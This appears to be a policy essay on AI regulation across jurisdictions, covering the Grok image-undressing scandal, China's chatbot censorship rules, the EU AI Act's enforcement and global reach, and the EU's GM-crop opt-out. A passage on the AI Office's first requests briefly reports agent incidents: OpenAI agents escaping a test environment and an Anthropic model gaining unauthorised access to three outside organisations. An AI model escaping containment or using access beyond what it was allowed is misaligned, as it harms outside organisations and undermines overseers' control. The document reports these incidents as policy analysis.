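Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and the images spread on the platform. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined images from posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those were of people presenting as women (Computer Weekly, 2026). Some were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services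 Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok, according to Ang's *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator had written to X and received two replies. The regulator objected that X was relying on users to report bad images and had not dealt with the tool's design (Marketing-Interactive, 2026). Britain and the EU opened investigations instead of blocking the service.

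| Jurisdiction | Measures in 2026 | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Investigation of X from 12 January; new offence of creating or requesting such images from 6 February | No finding by mid-October |
| European Union | Investigation of X from 26 January; ban on nudification systems from 2 December | No decision on X by early December |
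| Netherlands | Court order against X and xAI on 26 March | Penalty of €100,000 a day for disobedience, up to €10 million |

X announced its main changes on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a limit that applied to all users worldwide. X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the broadcaster DW.

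### Whether the national measures worked

A week after the blocks began, people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, or by changing a setting on their device, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). But a block that some people get around can still reduce a company's users. Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia obtained a letter setting out planned measures, which an official called "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

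It is hard to say how much credit either country deserves, because several governments were pressing X when it changed Grok. The changes were also incomplete. X had said that only paying subscribers could create or edit images, but The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still do so. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users told it the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

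Britain's slower route exposed a gap in its law. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and pornography providers. Ofcom (2026), the media regulator, could investigate the spread of the images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, where a user deals only with the chatbot. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to block a site, though it regards blocking as a serious step because of the effect on free expression. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks. In September, Ofcom had warned other platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

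The EU's Digital Services Act already applied to the case, since it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it has yet to enforce the existing ones, and notes that the American government is pressing Europe to enforce them less. Malaysia's twelve-day block was cruder than either investigation but produced a result within the month.

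### The European ban

The EU added a ban to its AI Act anyway, through a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems made to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this use, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters more for Grok, which xAI did not build to create such material.

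National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Victims can also go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies have far more to lose in Europe than an anonymous website does.

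Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. They had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture for its content, and six returned a nude image for free. A test on the first day cannot show what enforcement will achieve, and this one involved no real person who could refuse consent. But the sites' main precaution seemed to be a box in which users confirm that they have consent.

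The ban covers only images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures in the scandal that prompted it put women in bikinis, and it is unclear how many of those the ban would cover.

### Where acting alone stops working

A country can act alone against a service like Grok because the harm depends on access that the country can block. The company runs the model on its own servers and reaches users through local networks, app stores and payment firms. It can also vary the service by location, as X did, so one country's strict rule need not affect users elsewhere. In terms of the decentralisation theorem, each country can have the amount of protection it prefers.

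A national block works less well when the user and the victim live in different countries. If a man in a country without a similar law uploads a photograph of a woman in Jakarta for Grok to undress, Indonesia's block does not stop him. The Dutch order instead applies according to where the victim lives. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, an Amsterdam court prohibited X and xAI from letting anyone use Grok to undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while this remained possible. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch organisation that brought the case, argues that xAI must remove the function worldwide to comply, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live.

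This is the winning side's reading, but it is hard to see how else the company could comply. If the reading is right, a Dutch court has set a rule for every country. Few people would object in this case, but more might if a court used the same reasoning to shield its country's politicians from satire made abroad.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because people can use them without going through the company that made them. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A regulator can pursue such a site, its host and the search engine that lists it, but even if it succeeds, someone else can open another site with the same weights or run the model at home, where there is no service to block. Criminal law, such as Britain's new offence, still applies to the person who makes the image,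 but the police must first find out that the image exists. A rule on how developers release image models would apply before any image is made, but one country cannot impose it on all developers.

### China's rules before release

China regulates AI models' answers before the public sees them. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party adopted this list of twelve terms, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, in 2012. The measures prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as content that most countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

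In China, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, registration works as a licence. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard from that year, companies preparing for the process need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model has to learn acceptable answers about politics and cannot pass by avoiding the subject altogether.

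The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt those that only foreigners use. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. Formally, this is the kind of local choice the theory recommends. But because training is expensive, a developer that sells at home and abroad has good reason to train one model that satisfies the regulator and release it everywhere.

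### What reaches users abroad

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. Censored Chinese text in the training data might explain some of this. But the Chinese models also refused more questions than the American ones in English, where a wider range of sources exists, and this suggests deliberate tuning.

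Users can see when a model refuses a request, but they may not notice when it writes less secure code. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported on programs it had asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to write. About 19% had serious security flaws when the request contained no political detail. The share rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, could not establish the cause. It thought that political training might have had unintended side effects. If so, rules about political content can also affect unrelated work such as programming.

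Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A foreign user who dislikes a chatbot's answers can usually choose another. The spillover is more serious when the user does not know which model a product runs on. A bank's customer, for example, cannot tell whether its assistant uses downloaded Chinese weights or American ones.

### American models and American norms

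Pan and Xu's study could not show whether American models have political limits of their own, because all its questions were about China. Yan Tao and colleagues used a broader measure in a 2024 study, also in *PNAS Nexus*. They asked five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, trust and homosexuality, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

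No American law required that. It probably results from the training text and the people who rated the answers. It affects what the answers emphasize, whereas the Chinese rules block access to facts. A person in Cairo or Jakarta can still get an American model to explain a conservative view of the family. But the default answer matters when millions of people ask for advice without specifying whose values they want, and those people have no vote on what the default is.

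In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing the system.

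Unlike China's rules, the US order applies only to government purchases and lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give the model. Companies remain free to sell anything to the public. But the order defines neutrality partly by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that departs from it, and many governments would define neutrality differently. If a developer adjusted its main model to keep federal customers, the American definition would affect everyone who uses that model, though nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

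### Fine-tuning, national models and user choice

The easiest remedy is to ask a model to answer as a person from a given country would. When Tao and colleagues did this, the three newest models' answers moved closer to local values in 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but not in the rest. The remedy also relies on users knowing that the default answers reflect foreign values. Choosing among products may offer less variety than it seems to. In a 2025 study led by Lily Hong Zhang, the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models.

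Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the default itself. The AI search company Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics to retrain DeepSeek-R1, and released a version in February 2025 that answered questions the original had avoided. Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller model that Perplexity had retrained in the same way. It answered freely before they compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, but afterward it again refused some questions in line with the Chinese government's positions. A ministry that adapts a foreign model would therefore have to test the exact version it uses.

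Building a national model is the most ambitious response. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide AI sovereignty into control over data, computing power, models and norms. India has committed about $1.14 billion to a programme that supports computing and models in Indian languages, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are paying for models that work in Arabic first. In the paper's formal model, a country also chooses its openness to foreign technology, *O*, between 0 and 1. Openness brings a benefit of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grows ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of *pO*, which grows steadily. If the country gives sovereignty a weight of α and exposure a weight of λ, its best choice is

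*O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. A government that cares more about sovereignty or fears exposure more should be less open, but complete isolation is best only in extreme cases.

Singh and Sengupta offer this as a way to think about spending but do not test it against measurements. Their treatment of values is doubtful. They treat control over models as dependent on data and computing power, but assume that a country can buy alignment with local norms directly, however little control it has over the underlying model. Several national projects have in effect relied on that assumption. The Indian company Sarvam built an early model on weights from the French company Mistral, and a university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Qwen. Such models can work well in local languages at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, but their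 developers start with another country's choices and have to find the ones they want to undo.

A national model's fluency in a language does not show that it reflects the values of the people who speak it. Jonathan Rystrøm, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale compared models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in 2025, and found no consistent link between the two. A national model also reflects whatever its government regards as national values. Singh and Sengupta raise this problem for India, where the states often have authority over language and culture, and a minority may find a national model no more neutral than one from California.

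### Content rules that most countries share

Countries have little basis for a common rule on political speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, requires its parties to prohibit propaganda for war and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. The United States joined with a reservation protecting free speech, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Countries would find it even harder to agree on a treaty governing what AI may say about governments.

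Countries largely agree on banning sexual images of real children. More than 170 states, including China and the United States, have joined a 2000 UN protocol that requires them to criminalise child pornography, which it defines to include simulated acts. Countries agree less about computer-generated images that involve no real child. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such images in 2002, while Britain prohibits them.

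The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual images of adults, including fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. China requires face-editing services to tell their users to get the consent of the person shown. The countries that acted against Grok had different reasons. Malaysia's regulator also objected to obscene and indecent content as such, while the European ban depends on whether the person shown consented. These countries could still agree on a minimum rule that prohibits sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and Malaysia could keep its stricter rule.

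Existing treaties do not quite set that minimum standard. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states to criminalise the sharing of intimate images without consent. But it defines an intimate image as one that was private at the time of recording, which seems to leave out a fake made from an ordinary holiday photograph. It also covers only people who share images and places no duty on developers of the models that make them.

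An international minimum standard could require developers to test image models for this abuse before release and to take reasonable precautions, as the EU now does for systems on its market. Developers of open-weight models would have to build the precautions into the weights, for example by keeping explicit pictures out of the training data, because users can delete a separate filter. Determined users could train the ability back in, though that takes more skill than visiting a website. One permissive country is enough to make a model available everywhere, so a common rule would add something that national blocks cannot. That reason for a common rule applies to very little of what China or the United States requires of a chatbot's politics.

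## The EU AI Act: common rules for 27 countries and their effect abroad

The EU's AI Act puts 27 countries with different views about AI under one binding law. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed several duties and gave EU institutions more of the supervision.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, a form of law that binds companies directly in every member state (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). Most treaties instead bind governments, which then have to pass their own laws. The Act needed only a qualified majority of governments (at least 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population), and it would have bound any government that voted against it. All 27 endorsed the text in February 2024.

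### What Brussels decides and what countries keep

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole responsibility for supervising the developers of general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Central supervision makes sense for them because a model on sale in one member state is in practice available in all of them. If each of the 27 countries had its own supervisor, the most lenient one could decide which models reached the whole EU.

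Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also been the sole supervisor of a wider range of finished AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. It also supervises systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. There are exceptions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and for some systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

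National authorities supervise these exceptions and most other systems. They will mainly enforce the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit, where the harm falls mostly on people in their own country. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model therefore answers to a national authority. If that authority suspects a company the Office supervises of breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

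By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing, as reported in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Act does not apply to systems that an army, an agency or a private contractor uses exclusively for defence or national security, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a company sells the same system to the public and to an army, the public version still has to comply. Governments do not need to opt out, because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. A member state could therefore build a military system that endangered its neighbours without breaking the Act.

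Countries also have some choice over live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act prohibits it, with three narrow exceptions that each country may decide to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The exceptions cover searches for certain victims and missing people, threats such as terrorist attacks, and suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). A country can keep the full ban but cannot add further exceptions.

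Most of the Act is closer to a uniform rule. According to its first recital, it is meant to prevent member states from restricting AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, Irina Orssich of the AI Office said that countries may be stricter than the Act but not more relaxed. That is correct for facial recognition, the article's subject, and for laws that protect workers from their employers' use of AI. But it overstates countries' freedom under the Act as a whole, which has no general opt-out like the one in the EU's rules on crops.

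Governments can still legislate on matters the Act does not cover. In 2025 Italy introduced prison sentences for people who cause harm by spreading deepfakes, and required parental consent before children under 14 use AI.

| Matter | Who supervises | What a country can choose |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | Very little |
| Systems built on a company's own model, or part of the largest platforms | AI Office, with exceptions | Whether to ask the Office to act |
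| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Mostly national authorities | Which body enforces the rules; stronger protection for workers |
| Live facial recognition by police | National courts or independent authorities | Whether to allow any of the three exceptions |
| Defence and national security | Each country | Everything |

### The duties of model developers

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why.

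More duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, and can change the threshold without a new law. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the European safety duties but not the Californian ones. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by mid-2025.

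The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce those risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

The Act's duty to assess risks covers only those "at Union level". On a literal reading, a developer that found a danger confined to Indonesia would not have to reduce it. In practice, Indonesians would still benefit from any safeguard the developer trained into the model to reduce risks in Europe.

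The Act leaves the method of testing open. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### Fines and the first months of enforcement

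Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* (European Commission). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

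The same limits apply to most breaches involving finished systems, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, and the higher fines for nudification systems apply to all practices the Act prohibits. The Omnibus also lets the Office charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to obey certain orders about a system.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received questions about either safety or copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that Brussels could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Regnier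 called the Act "fully enforced", although the duties for high-risk uses had not yet begun. By early December there had been no reports of a fine against a model developer.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern two agent incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

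Both sides can cite the Act's wording in their support. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will have little control over a model until it reaches the market. Much of the internal use that led to the Medicare breach would then be outside its control.

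The Office also has limited means to find out what happens inside a laboratory. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. When the Office investigates a finished system, its officials can enter only the company's premises in the EU. For a laboratory in California, they depend on the documents and access that the company provides.

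### The two forms of the Brussels effect

The Act applies to any company that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. A Brazilian firm that ranks job applicants for a Portuguese employer would have to comply, even if it ran the software entirely in Brazil.

EU rules can affect people who have no connection with Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She calls the effect de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. She calls it de jure when other governments copy the EU's laws, sometimes at the request of companies that already follow them and want their domestic competitors to do the same.

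In Bradford's account, the de facto effect requires a large market, a regulator with the skill and will to be strict, customers who will not leave to escape the rule, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions. AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice, so a European duty to test the model or protect its weights affects the version that everyone uses. A filter or label is much easier to limit to one region, as X did with some of Grok's restrictions on images. The effect should therefore be stronger for duties about training than for duties about the finished service.

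### Who signed the Code and what companies withheld

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, contained 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

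American companies' signing of the Code is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than it seems. Signing carried little risk while the Commission could not impose fines, and a signatory could expect an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Several signatories already had safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and many developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Code made these promises more detailed and gave a regulator a reason to ask about them, but it is hard to identify a safety test that a company runs worldwide only because of European rules.

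The rules on labels and training data offer somewhat better evidence. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate European code on marking AI-generated content, and one signatory, OpenAI, has extended its marks to audio, according to 高. If OpenAI marks the same files for everyone, people outside Europe benefit too, though the company began marking images before the European duty applied. The summaries of training content are public, so an author in Canada can read them as easily as one in France.

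Companies can also respond by withholding or delaying products in Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model family it released in April 2025, did not grant people living in the EU or companies based there the right to use the family's multimodal models. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in most countries in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American launch.

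Few of these delays resulted from the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors, and Meta had earlier complained about uncertainty over data protection. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not begun when these companies made their decisions. The cases show that a company can sometimes delay its European release instead of choosing between one global version and two regional ones. Most of the delays lasted months, which suggests that the European market was worth the cost of compliance.

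### Laws modelled on the Act

South Korea has come closest to copying the Act. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, requires labels on generated content and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. But its compute threshold is higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and Korean legislators avoided penalties that might drive companies away. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

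Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it a year later. By contrast, Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties, Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Britain has no general AI statute. California's SB 53, like the Code's safety chapter, requires a documented safety framework and incident reports, but its drafters could also draw on what American companies were already doing.

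This effect is weaker than the one that followed the EU's data protection law of 2018, which Bradford and others treat as a leading example. Other governments have adopted the idea of sorting AI by risk more readily than strict duties or large fines. A company gains little from complying worldwide if most governments require less, so other countries' laws do little to strengthen the de facto effect.

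### Rules that outsiders had no vote on

To the extent that the Brussels effect works, people outside the EU live with decisions made by politicians they did not elect. A model may refuse a request from a user in Nairobi because its developer wanted to satisfy the AI Office. The Act's drafters also intended it to reflect European values, which Kenyans may not share. The drafting of the Code had nearly 1,000 participants, including companies and researchers from outside Europe, but they could only advise.

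The usual reply is that companies choose whether to enter the European market. The EU sets conditions for selling there, as every country does for cars or medicines, and a Californian company decides whether to use the same version in Nairobi. This is a reasonable answer to a large developer, which could withhold a model from Europe as Meta did, but it is less convincing for the Kenyan user, who took no part in the company's decision.

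A better reply is that outsiders would have no vote without European rules either. They would live with the choices of American or Chinese developers and governments, as Europeans also do. How much the lack of a vote matters depends on the kind of rule. Few people are worse off because a developer has checked whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The AI Act's duties for frontier models are mostly of this kind, so the objection is weaker against them than it would be against a European standard for political speech.

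### American pressure and the postponements

The American government opposed European regulation of technology throughout 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris against excessive regulation. In April, the American mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice in a letter to the Commission. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral and SAP among the possible targets. Most of these threats were about taxes and the EU's laws on platforms, so their effect on the AI Act is difficult to isolate.

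European companies wanted relief too, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the Act's main duties began. That month the Commission ruled out any pause, then on 19 November it proposed the Omnibus. Lawmakers separated it from a wider package so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

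| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification systems | None | December 2026 |

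The official explanation is that the law was not ready to apply. The Omnibus cites delays in producing technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and in appointing national authorities. The figure of eight governments out of 27 supports that account. But competitiveness was also a stated aim. The European Commission described its goal as "innovation-friendly implementation", and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, mentions making the EU more competitive in technology.

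Late standards explain only some of the changes in the Omnibus. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will count as high-risk, weakens the duty to train staff about AI, and moves AI in machinery to a separate law. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design, although suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Still, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) fairly warns businesses against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

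American pressure poorly explains which rules the EU postponed. The duties for general-purpose models kept their date, although they fall mainly on American companies and the American mission had objected directly to the Code. The longest delays were for rules that affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. The Commission also fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, despite American objections. Pressure may still have discouraged the AI Office from imposing fines, but four months of enforcement is too short to tell.

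Fear of foreign competition is a more plausible cause, since European companies said the Act would put them at a disadvantage to rivals elsewhere. That fear and the missing standards were enough to delay the rules on use. The fear did not delay enforcement against frontier developers, probably because the EU has few such developers to lose and because the duty depends on where a company sells. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply with the Act to sell its model in the EU. The postponements therefore show that a region may relax binding rules when they burden its own industry, but not that a region with a large market must give up conditions on access to it.

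The Commission has promised to have guidance and standards in place before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If the guidance and standards are ready and the EU still postpones the duties again, competition will be the much more likely explanation.

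## Genetically modified crops: common safety review, national opt-out

Under the AI Act, a member state has almost no way to refuse a general-purpose model that the rest of the EU accepts. EU law gives countries more freedom over genetically modified (GM) crops. An EU agency assesses whether a crop is safe, and each country may then ban its farmers from growing it. The EU adopted this arrangement in 2015, after more than fifteen years of disagreement over GM crops.

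### The deadlock

A company needs a single authorisation to sell a GM crop in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives an opinion on the risks to health and the environment, the Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it by qualified majority.

An earlier version of this procedure worked in 1998, when governments approved MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, by ten votes to one with four abstentions. In June 1999, however, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the resulting moratorium as a political decision to wait for stricter rules. No EU institution formally adopted the moratorium, but approvals stopped. Some countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

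The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export GM grain, took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The case, *EC–Biotech*, mainly concerned a WTO agreement that lets members protect human, animal and plant health but requires them to have scientific grounds. In its September 2006 report, the panel found that the moratorium lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and unduly delayed approvals, according to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*.

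The panel also ruled against all the national bans in the case. The bans were not based on a proper risk assessment, so the panel could presume that they lacked sufficient scientific evidence (WTO, 2006). The agreement allows provisional bans when too little is known to assess a risk, but according to a summary on the treaty database InforMEA, the panel saw no sign that the evidence was insufficient for an assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, and the complainants had not challenged the EU's approval system itself.

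The ruling did not end the deadlock. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms* (2015) found that governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM product under the 2003 authorisation law. In an informal vote on another maize in 2014, five governments voted in favour, 19 voted against and four abstained. Votes were weighted by country size, so even 19 were not enough to reject it.

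When governments cannot reach a decision, the Commission must make it. The Commission had found no legal basis for an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considered safe. Nine countries had used emergency clauses to keep MON810 out. Those clauses required evidence of a danger to health or the environment, but the Commission observed that governments' objections to GM products were mostly not scientific. A government that opposed GM farming for other reasons therefore had to argue that the crop was dangerous.

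### How the opt-out works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave governments other ways to refuse. The procedure has four steps:

1. EFSA's safety assessment applies to the whole EU, and no country may base an opt-out on a conflicting view of the risks.
2. While an application is pending, a country can ask for the authorisation to exclude all or part of its territory. It does not have to give a reason. The company has 30 days to object, and if it stays silent, the exclusion takes effect.
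3. If the company objects, or the country did not ask in time, the country can still ban the crop after the EU approves it, but only on "compelling grounds". The directive lists environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, socio-economic effects, keeping GM material out of other products, agricultural policy and public policy. Public policy is not enough on its own. The ban must also be proportionate and must not discriminate.
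4. The country sends a draft of such a ban to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which nobody may plant the crop there. The Commission can comment but cannot veto the ban.

A government could argue, for example, that its island is too small to keep GM maize apart from organic maize, but not that the maize is poisonous. If new evidence of danger appears, it can still use the emergency clauses.

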